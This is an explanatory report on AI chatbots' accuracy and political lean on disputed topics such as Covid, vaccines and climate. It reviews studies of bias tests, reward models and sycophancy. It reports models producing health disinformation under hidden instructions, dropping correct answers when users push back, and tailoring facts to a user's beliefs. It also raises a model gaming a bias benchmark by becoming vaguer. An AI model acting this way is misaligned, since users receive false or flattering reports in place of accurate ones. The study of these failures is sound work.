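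The evidence in March 2020 indicated that Covid-19 rarely made children seriously ill. Nobody knew how much children spread it, but they were known to spread flu readily, so governments had reason to worry. Most of the world's governments closed their schools. Closing them for a few weeks was defensible given the uncertainty, but keeping them closed required fresh justification as evidence arrived.

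Sweden provided some of the best evidence on school closures because it kept lower secondary schools open while older pupils studied at home. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues compared the two groups and found that parents of children in open schools had about 17% higher odds of infection. Teachers in those schools were infected at about twice the rate of teachers who taught online. Closures also harmed learning. When Per Engzell and colleagues examined tests of about 350,000 Dutch primary pupils after an eight-week closure, they found that the pupils had lost about a fifth of a year's learning. The losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education.

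The claims that "schools don't spread the virus" and that "children will easily catch up" were both wrong. People who accept this can still disagree about how much lost learning a given fall in infections is worth, and their answers may depend on whether they are teachers, parents or neither. A chatbot that answered "the science says schools must close" in 2020, or "the science proves closures were a mistake" today, would be presenting a judgement about that trade-off as a scientific finding.

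The origin of the COVID-19 virus is a purely empirical question, but the answer affects who is blamed, relations with China and rules for laboratories. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Early genetic evidence favoured a natural origin, but nobody had inspected the Wuhan laboratory records that could have ruled out an accident. The statement's main organiser, Peter Daszak, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and The Lancet had not disclosed this connection. In 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made, then reversed this policy later that year.

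Later research strengthened the case for a natural origin by showing that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another. The FBI favours a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and the CIA adopted the same view with low confidence in January 2025, while several others have leaned towards a natural origin. In April 2025 the White House replaced a federal Covid-19 information site with a page presenting the laboratory origin as established. Two months later, WHO's expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had withheld information. A chatbot that repeated the White House's position would again be more certain than most of the government's analysts. A good answer today would call the question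 unsettled, describe the evidence for the market and say which records are missing.

On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy predicted that AI might contradict people who claim that a vaccine "will prevent transmission and infection". Some officials did promise too much in 2021, but an answer that Covid-19 vaccines "don't do that" would also be wrong, because they substantially reduced infection for some months, though less so after the Omicron variant spread. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* reports that when official guidance changes, people online often treat the change as proof that earlier statements were "lies". An answer can make this reaction less likely by giving the date of the advice and what new evidence, if any, led to the change.

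### How chatbots answer disputed health questions

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten each on vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated a fifth of the 250 answers "highly problematic" and another 30% "somewhat problematic", according to *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, which fits the finding in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* that models resisted sceptical questions about vaccines. Tiller's team worded many questions to invite misinformation, so the overall error rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions. All five chatbots have had newer models since the test.

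A developer's instructions can affect a chatbot's answer more than the question does. In 2025 Natansh Modi and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to answer health questions falsely, in a scientific tone and with invented references. They asked about familiar myths, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. Of 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave disinformation every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 40% of cases. The instructions were malicious, but the result suggests that a chatbot instructed to rely on a bad source could repeat its claims convincingly.

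Models may also accept a claim because it looks official. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with invented medical claims placed in different kinds of text. The models accepted about 47% of the false claims in realistic hospital discharge notes but only about 9% of those in Reddit posts. Giving a hospital more weight than an anonymous post is usually sensible, but it becomes a weakness when the official-looking document is wrong, as with the CDC's page on autism.

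*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal trial at a University of Pennsylvania research centre. Staff asked ChatGPT the kinds of questions parents ask, including whether the vaccine causes autism, whether it contains toxic ingredients and how to justify refusing it. ChatGPT cited the CDC for the recommended two doses. On autism, however, it answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine is not a cause, which contradicted the wording the CDC had adopted the previous November.

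The trial was too small to give an error rate, and the answers could have been more helpful to a sceptic. When the staff asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks, ChatGPT offered to separate papers on real side effects from those later contradicted or retracted, but listed no papers. It could have cited research on fever-related seizures, a real but uncommon side effect. It did find a Philadelphia practice that accepts unvaccinated children, and explained that its doctors might not sign exemptions.

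## Whether measured left-leaning answers show bias or accuracy

Most published tests place chatbots' answers on the political left. Some readers take this as proof of bias, while others reply that the facts happen to favour the left. Both explanations can be partly right, and most tests can't separate them. For example, a test could count ChatGPT's correct answer on vaccines and autism as left-wing because a Republican administration's health secretary disputes it.

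### How a test assigns a lean

The simplest way to measure a chatbot's political leaning is to give it a quiz written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements and places the respondent on an economic scale and a social one. The quiz's authors decide which way each answer counts. Most of the statements are value judgements, but one, that astrology accurately explains many things, is an empirical claim.

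Election quizzes compare a model's answers with the positions of parties or candidates. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters to parties, and found that models agreed most with left-leaning parties. Danish researchers used a candidate test from their country's 2022 general election. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), popular chatbots placed in the centre or left of it, and tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

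*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a finer scale, built from Americans' answers to a 2022 election survey. For each issue, the scale follows the line along which people differ most, with the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. On climate, the median voter and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.33, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored −0.24, to the left of the average strong Democrat. On abortion, both models were to the left of the average strong Democrat, at −0.21.

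These methods measure how closely a model's answers match the views of certain people or parties, not whether the answers are true. If Democrats accept a well-supported claim and Republicans reject it, any model that accepts the claim scores further left, as would a careful scientist who took the same test.

### Ten questions and three models

Suppose a test has ten one-point questions, five about facts and five about values. The correct answer counts as left-wing on four of the factual questions (say, human-caused warming, evolution, vaccines and autism, and callbacks for Black applicants) and as right-wing on the fifth (whether genetically modified food is safe to eat). A model that gives both sides equal weight on a question earns half a point for each side.

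| Model | Factual questions (left–right) | Value questions (left–right) | Total (left–right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on facts, even on values | 4–1 | 2.5–2.5 | 6.5–3.5 |
| Hedges on facts, favours the left on values | 2.5–2.5 | 4–1 | 6.5–3.5 |
| Hedges on everything | 2.5–2.5 | 2.5–2.5 | 5–5 |

The first model makes no mistakes and takes no side, but the factual questions put its score well to the left. Without them, its score would be balanced. The second model gets the same total by being vague about facts and partisan about values. The third looks perfectly neutral because it treats evolution as an open question. A developer could train a model to score 5–5 on this test by making it less accurate.

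The result also depends on who chose the facts. With four right-coded facts and one left-coded fact, an accurate model would appear right-wing. Balancing the list would help, but someone would still have to decide which facts are equally important. Scoring accuracy and lean separately is better. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) partly separates them by listing vaccine safety and human-caused warming under "scientific consensus", apart from items such as whether Lula was a better president of Brazil than Bolsonaro. Other researchers mix the two. One study of how models adapt to users codes "yes, extreme weather is increasing" as a liberal answer.

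However, factual questions can't explain all of the measured lean. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked two Claude and two GPT models to vote yes or no on policies on which experts have no clear consensus. All four supported universal healthcare, more immigration, less restrictive abortion laws and government housing for homeless people. They also rejected a statement of the opposite view on each issue, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever they read.

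Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, found a similar lean with a different design. He described five economic policies, including tax changes and trade liberalisation, and varied their predicted effects on outcomes such as growth, unemployment, inequality and government debt. Models rated each of 640 scenarios 100 times. They gave unemployment, inequality and environmental harm more weight than growth, inflation or debt. Because the scenarios supplied the predicted effects, the ratings depend little on a model's knowledge of the facts. How much growth to give up for less inequality is mostly a question of values.

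Both experiments made the models give verdicts they might have avoided in ordinary conversation. The results are good evidence that the models can show a preference when someone asks for a recommendation, but weaker evidence of how often users encounter it.

### The MIT study of models trained on true statements

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) gave some apparent support to the idea that accuracy itself produces a left lean. The MIT team studied reward models, which developers use in training to rate possible answers so that the chatbot learns to produce answers that get high ratings.

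The researchers first tested three existing reward models that had learned from human preferences, and all three favoured left-leaning statements. Then they trained their own on nothing but true and false statements, drawn from four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people to repeat common misconceptions
- FEVER, which contains claims about people and things in Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
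- about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study

Researchers trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets, 12 combinations in all. Each model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left.

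Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the left lean. The first was that the datasets contained political material. A keyword search and manual check found some in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and the team removed it before training. The second was that the model was responding to style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, for example, a model could learn to give both lower scores. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. It showed the same lean on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini but not on the other three datasets, so style explains only part of the result.

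A third explanation is that the models learned what is true and the left is correct more often. The study's breakdown by topic offers little support for this. The models had a baseline lean of −0.050, where negative numbers favour the left, and each topic added to or subtracted from it.

| Topic | Added to the baseline | Total lean |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.182 | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.074 | −0.124 |
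| Climate change | −0.016 | −0.066 |
| Taxation | +0.081 | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.201 | +0.151 |

Climate change added almost nothing to the left lean, an amount too small to distinguish from zero. If the lean came from learning facts, it should have been strong on climate, where the left's central empirical claim has the most evidence behind it. The lean was much larger on labour unions, where people disagree mainly about interests and values, and statements about taxes tilted right. In the reward models trained on human preferences, by contrast, climate added more to the left lean than any other topic. The people who rated answers for those models, or the text the models were first trained on, are a likelier source of that lean than a general ability to recognise truth.

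The political statements, which GPT-3.5 wrote, also have problems. Many are pure value judgements, which nobody could rank by learning facts from science or Wikipedia, and both statements in the clean-energy pair could be true. GPT-3.5 was also better at writing left-leaning statements. Another model rated the left-leaning ones 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative. The study is good evidence that training on apparently neutral facts can produce a political lean, but it does little to show that the lean is accurate.

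Exler and colleagues later found the same connection with size, with larger models closer to Germany's left-leaning parties. Larger models know more, but they also absorb more of the patterns in their training text, and either could explain the result. The second explanation fits better because their test, the Wahl-O-Mat, asks mostly about policy rather than facts. It also fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that the stances models express closely match those in their training data.

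*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The argument has some merit because a developer who trains a model to avoid demeaning minorities has taken a position on some cultural disputes. But harmlessness doesn't determine the right rate of income tax, and a conservative could argue that abortion is a harm. The argument works only if "harm" is defined as the left defines it.

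### What the newer tests reward

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six leading models. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes the questions as being about controversial political matters. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers and that DeepSeek's model also leaned strongly left. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab, leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both perspectives in 93% of cases.

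The result for Arya suggests that marketing a chatbot as conservative, or even trying to make it so, doesn't easily remove the lean. A high percentage of answers that "presented both perspectives" is reassuring only if the questions have no settled factual answer. Presenting both perspectives on abortion would give the user the best case for each side, but doing so on whether vaccines cause autism would be false balance.

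OpenAI had published its own measure the previous October. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and another complains that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 then grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

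- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts made the models' answers more biased than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is low partly because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

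OpenAI's definitions handle factual questions fairly well. The first fault covers dismissive language "beyond factual disagreement", so a model may tell users that they are wrong. The fourth fault applies only where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist, so a model that rejects a link between vaccines and autism shouldn't lose points for leaving out the other side. But someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. In this test, OpenAI wrote the instructions and its own model applied them. The test also excluded web search, so it doesn't measure slant in the choice of sources.

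Anthropic tests whether Claude is even-handed, meaning that it treats requests from opposing political sides with equal care, depth and willingness. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and one defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of a sample, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time.

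In May 2026, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran newer models on Anthropic's prompts.

| Developer | 2025 model and score | 2026 model and score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 95% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 66% | – |
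| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 82% |

The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the graders differed and system prompts can change the scores noticeably, but Grok's fall is still large. GPT-5.5's 90% is compatible with its last place in the Post's test, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one of them when a user simply asks a question.

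Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused to answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, at 46%, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. These figures are harder to interpret than the main score, because a response may not need a counterargument when the user has asked for a persuasive essay.

Anthropic wants both answers in a pair to offer similar "strength of evidence", which causes a problem for factual questions. The standard is reasonable for two healthcare plans, where citing studies for one and slogans for the other would be unfair. But in some prompts the user asks what research supports a position, or asks the model to evaluate the evidence for it. Suppose one user asks for research showing that humans caused recent warming and another asks for research showing that natural cycles did. An honest model will give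 the first user much stronger evidence. A grader that required similar strength would mark the model down, and the model could raise its score by making weak studies sound better than they are.

Anthropic's rules for Claude, which require factual accuracy, are better than this criterion. A grader could apply them by checking whether each answer represents the available evidence correctly and comparing the two answers only for courtesy, effort and willingness to help.

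### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues measured a less visible kind of slant, then tried to remove it. They asked GPT-5.5 for an attack on Christianity and for one on Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, and offered to criticise particular doctrines, movements and practices instead. No fact about either religion requires this difference, so it can't be justified as accuracy.

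Their test asks models to argue for and against each subject in 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. One score measures whether the tone and framing are consistent within a pair, and another measures whether the answers are substantive and helpful. A model that hedges everything will score well on consistency and badly on helpfulness, while one that enthusiastically adopts whatever view the user wants will do the reverse. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistency and 76.3% for helpfulness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and 72.8%. Gemini's success in the Post's test therefore doesn't mean that its language is even-handed.

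The researchers then retrained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Chinese model, with about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, another model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the most credit to an answer midway between the two. The training multiplied this credit by a score for helpfulness, so a noncommittal answer earned little, however balanced, and a useless one earned nothing. Qwen's score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% for consistent framing and from 51.6% to 95.1% for helpfulness, higher than any other model they tested. On Anthropic's prompts, its score rose from 82% to 98%.

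Penalising evasion improves on tests that a model can pass by being vague. It is right for factual questions and for persuasive essays that a user has requested. But under OpenAI's rules, the model should take no stance on a question such as whether to legalise euthanasia, and an answer that followed those rules could lose credit on this test for evasion.

Aiming for the midpoint is riskier. If the left-leaning example attributes all recent warming to humans and the right-leaning one attributes none, the midpoint attributes half, which is false. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only contested framing and maintains consensus positions, but they acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. Whether the method keeps answers accurate therefore depends on which topics a developer applies it to. Their further tests covered even-handedness, policy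 preferences and how much the model values different people's lives, so they wouldn't show whether it had become less accurate about warming or vaccines.

Equal treatment can be inaccurate for people as well as for claims. If one president oversaw a worse recession than another, an honest criticism of his economic record will be harsher. A paired test can detect a difference in treatment, but somebody has to check whether the facts justify it.

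### Facts that are awkward for the left

If a model's answers lean left only because they are accurate, it should be just as plain when the evidence contradicts positions common on the left. Environmental groups and green parties have long led the opposition to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and many on the left support rent control. A fair test would match such subjects with ones where the evidence contradicts positions common on the right, at the same level of expert agreement, and compare how directly the model answers. The model would be applying two standards if it stated in one sentence that humans are warming the climate but added three paragraphs of "concerns" when asked whether genetically modified food is safe.

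The evidence suggests that AI answers on genetically modified food are fairly accurate. The 2025 experiment by Fulay and colleagues included ten statements about genetically modified food, tariffs, vaccination, fluoride in water and carbon emissions, subjects on which they judged that experts largely agree. Across four models, 39 of the 40 answers matched the experts' view. The exception came from Claude Sonnet, which rejected the statement that genetically modified food should be allowed because it is safe, though it also rejected a ban. Hausfather also found Grok accurate on genetically modified food.

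However, a yes or no doesn't show how plainly a model would answer in its own words. Several of the statements are policy recommendations, such as that schools should require vaccination. Tariffs have also become a poor test of left-wing bias, since President Trump is now their best-known American supporter.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on nuclear safety. A good question would ask how many people die per unit of electricity, including deaths from accidents and air pollution. By the usual estimates, nuclear power is far safer than coal and about as safe as wind. Asking whether a country should build reactors would be a bad test of accuracy, because the answer also depends on their cost and on what people think of storing the waste.

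Rent control has had slightly more attention. In a 2012 University of Chicago poll of leading American economists, 81% disagreed that limits on rent increases had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, and 2% agreed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was instructed to persuade people of the economists' view on several subjects where economists broadly agree, including rent control. The model could evidently argue the case, but because it had been instructed to, the experiment doesn't show how it would have answered a simple question about rent control. A good answer would report the likely damage to supply, add that rent control does protect many existing tenants, and leave the user to weigh the two.

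A German test suggests that models may reject claims about some parties more readily than claims about others. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models with questions containing false claims about political parties. A GPT model rejected false claims connected with the far-right AfD more firmly than those about other parties, even when it had little information about the subject. Those rejections were correct, but a model that rejects claims because of the party involved rather than the facts may also reject true ones.

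The largest body of evidence comes from economics. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) searched 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each about whether one thing raises or lowers another, for cases where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would predict different results. For example, the first group might expect that a higher minimum wage would not reduce employment, while the second might expect that it would. In 878 cases the published finding matched one side's prediction, the pro-government side's in 507 and the pro-market side's in 371.

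Twenty models then predicted the findings. On average they were right in 70.3% of the cases that favoured the pro-government side and 59.8% of those that favoured the pro-market side. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate on the pro-government cases. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Correct when the finding was pro-government | Correct when the finding was pro-market |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% |
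| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |

This test avoids the flaw in the ten-question example because it compares accuracy on both sides and doesn't count a correct answer as a lean. The gap was widest in healthcare, at 20.2 percentage points, and almost absent in trade, at 1.0. After the researchers matched the cases for difficulty, the gap was still 9.5 points. ChatGPT showed a similar pattern in the Just Facts test, where it did worse on falsehoods from the left than on those from the right.

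Some of the gap could come from sensible guessing, because pro-government findings made up 58% of the cases. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest, choosing the pro-government answer 58% of the time, would get about 79% of the pro-government cases right and 71% of the pro-market ones. That is a gap of eight points without any political preference, and matching for difficulty wouldn't remove it. The published findings may also be a skewed sample, since economists choose what to study and journals choose what to print. Whatever the cause, a user who relies on the model would receive more errors in one direction.

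Lee and colleagues found that two Qwen models had the gap before post-training and that it widened afterward, so both the pretraining text and post-training probably contribute. The newest models in the study tended to have smaller gaps. Three of them did slightly better on pro-market findings and were among the more accurate models on those findings, which is evidence against the idea that an accurate model must lean left.

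## Whether AI models change factual answers to suit the user

If a chatbot's answer is a report of consensus, the facts in it should be the same for every user, whatever their age, politics or language. If a model answers that humans are warming the planet when a Green voter asks, but that the cause is still debated when a sceptic asks, one of them has received a false report. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users, or to say what they seem to want, "sycophancy".

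A sycophantic model agrees with users whether they lean left or right, so a political test that tells the model nothing about the user can miss the sycophancy. Under Goldman's test for experts, a model's agreement is no evidence that a user is right if the model would also have agreed with the opposite view.

### When a user disagrees with a correct answer

On November 16, 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. The best models answered between 88% and 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), which carries the UN's own news story, reports that every model abandoned correct answers.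 Some denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

In *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, Das (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, so a model that began at 90% would end at 55% to 59%. Every model abandoned some correct answers, but on average the models kept most of them.

News stories have sometimes made the results sound worse than the UN reported. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that every model confirmed false statements, but according to the UN's story, only some did. Kitson (2026) writes in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that eight out of ten models changed their responses after mild disagreement or a fabricated claim. But the UN reported that, of the answers that changed, about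 eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement.

That figure alone is damaging. A model should change its answer when a user produces a good study it has not considered, but "I don't think that's right" contains no evidence. If accuracy fell only because correct answers were abandoned, this happened on about 26 of every 100 questions at this first step.

Tests that use made-up evidence are harder to interpret, because a model that accepts a convincing forgery may be gullible rather than sycophantic. In another part of the UNESCO study, even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that any new claim in a prompt might sway a model, whoever makes it. This would fit the earlier finding that models often accepted false medical claims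 in realistic hospital notes. The user gets a wrong answer in either case, but a gullible model needs to check sources better, while a sycophantic one needs training that doesn't reward agreement.

Older studies found the same weakness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" had led models to drop between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when users simply stated them. Presenting the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model. This fits the UNESCO result, in which most of the effect appeared before the user claimed any expertise.

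Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, told Kitson that models are "incentivised to agree with their user". Post-training could well cause this, since people who compare answers may prefer the one that agrees with them. But it can't be the whole explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a finding that, even before post-training, small models abandon about half their answers when challenged without any argument.

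Some evidence is more encouraging. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested three small open models with users who voiced doubt while asking their question. When users were strongly sceptical about climate, Llama 3.1 8B asserted the consensus roughly three times as often. This result may differ from the UNESCO researchers' because these users expressed doubt before the model had answered, while the UNESCO researchers attacked an answer it had already given. But over five turns of growing scepticism, Llama stated basic climate facts less firmly, though it corrected myths more firmly. On vaccines, its corrections of myths weakened slightly even after a single sceptical question.

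A model can also accommodate a user's false belief without endorsing it. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) therefore counts a move from the correct answer to "uncertain" separately from a move to the user's false belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The sycophantic answer mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated". It doesn't endorse the link, but it omits that researchers have looked for one and found none. A study that counted only outright agreement would miss this kind of false balance.

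### When the model knows something about the user

The UNESCO researchers openly disagreed with the models, while the campaign group Global Witness tested whether chatbots would adapt to users who had revealed no views on climate. Its *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) presented ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok with two invented users, one with mainstream scientific beliefs and one with conspiratorial ones. According to The Nerve, chatbots gave climate denial to users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid-19.

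The three chatbots behaved quite differently. Radio Free's *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation*, which reproduces the group's press release, quotes Grok telling the sceptic that the climate "crisis" is "long-term, uncertain & politicised". Grok also questioned whether somebody was manipulating climate data. ChatGPT recommended climate sceptics too, but with a warning. Meta AI made similar recommendations to both users, including climate activists and official bodies.

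Grok's description is partly defensible, because climate change is politicised and the size of future damage is uncertain. But the cause of the warming is not uncertain, and a user's doubts about a vaccine don't justify giving them a different account of it. Hausfather had found Grok accurate on climate, which shows how a test with neutral users could miss the problem. The investigation can't show how common such answers are, because it used only two personas and the campaign group behind it had reason to publish its most striking examples. The chatbots have also moved to newer models since December 2025.

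Less obvious cues may also affect answers. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real chatbot conversations, held by 1,396 people, and had two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, answer it. The questions included 132 on politically charged subjects that required a "Yes" or "No". Both models gave more liberal answers to Hispanic users than to White ones, and to women and non-binary people than to men. They gave more conservative answers to Black users and to older people.

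These effects were small. For sex and ethnicity, the average differences on the political questions were about 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale. A shift of 0.1 would raise the probability of a liberal answer from 50% to 52.5%. Opposite shifts on different questions could cancel out in these averages, so the effect on a single question may be larger. The models' practical advice also varied by user. They recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, though the largest gap was just over $400. They were also less likely to advise older people to see a doctor than younger people with the same symptoms.

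Kearney and colleagues coded a "Yes" to "Do humans cause climate change?" as liberal, and measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Their political result therefore shows that different groups received different answers, but not which group received worse ones. A liberal shift makes the climate answer more accurate, but could make an answer about rent control less accurate. Other questions, such as whether bans on assault weapons significantly reduce mass shootings, have no settled answer.

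The paper's title is also slightly overstated. Some of the original users had been asked to discuss their values or something controversial, and some may have stated their identity or opinions outright, so the models may have responded to what these people said as well as how they talked. Both models are also well behind current ones.

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, including climate statistics, affirmative action and Covid-19 vaccines. They ran the test in November 2025 and repeated each request for 100 invented Americans, whose descriptions included age, sex, education and occupation. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. The average was 0.856, and models' scores ranged from 0.672 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.914 for Grok 4.

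Chatbots' answers vary even when the same person asks twice, so Banyas and colleagues also asked each model one question 100 times for one persona. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different personas differed more than these repeated answers did. When the researchers compared only the organisations, agencies and other names in the answers, this was true of just 14 models. They concluded that models mostly changed their emphasis. The repeated question was about the health effects of genetically modified food, so it provides only a rough baseline for the other 14 topics.

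A model's score falls whether it changes what an answer emphasizes or simplifies the answer for younger users, though simplifying is much easier to defend. When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3 Max began with enforcement for a group of personas with an average age of 39, and with geography for a group that had an average age of 21 and contained more women. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 a simpler answer that compared border documents to a library card.

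Similarity doesn't measure truth, so a model that repeated one falsehood to everybody would score very well. Political sensitivity can't explain all the variation, because the least consistent topic was housing costs. Grok 4's top score is compatible with Grok's performance in the Global Witness test, because Banyas and colleagues varied mainly who the user was, while Global Witness varied what the user believed. A chatbot may ignore who the user is but still adapt its answers to the user's beliefs. Newer models have replaced most of those in the benchmark, so its ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

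### When the question comes in another language

The language of a question can affect a model's answer, even when the user has not expressed an opinion. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, January 2026) reported tests of nine models on 24 political issues, mostly outside the United States. Seven issues involved countries with different languages, and the researchers asked seven of the models about these in both languages. The models' stances reversed in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). For example, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in a dispute over Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

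Alali and colleagues think the training text in each language contains more of that country's case. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require models to tailor their answers to please the user. Some reversals may be random, though, because every model changed its stance at least once when the researchers merely reworded a question. The questions also pressed models to say which side was justified, which is partly a value judgement. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model would give Greeks and Turks different accounts of global warming.

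For climate facts, the UNESCO study found a smaller but still important effect. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The models gave almost twice as many wrong answers in Swahili as in English. These errors don't favor any political side, but they mean some users get the consensus less reliably than others.

An answer that stays the same when challenged can still be wrong. In one of Alali and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 answered that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring, then reversed its answer after a brief counterargument. In another, DeepSeek's model called allegations of human-rights violations in Xinjiang unfounded and kept that answer after a counterargument. GPT-5 changed its answer too easily on a question that historians dispute, but DeepSeek's unchanged answer was worse because it dismissed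 substantial evidence. The study's models, including GPT-5, are no longer the newest.

### What a tailored answer may change

Good teachers and doctors adapt their explanations to each person, and a chatbot can do the same without changing the facts. The table sorts the kinds of change researchers have found, along with a few ordinary ones, by whether they affect only the explanation or also the facts.

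| What changes | Example | Can a defender justify it? |
|---|---|---|
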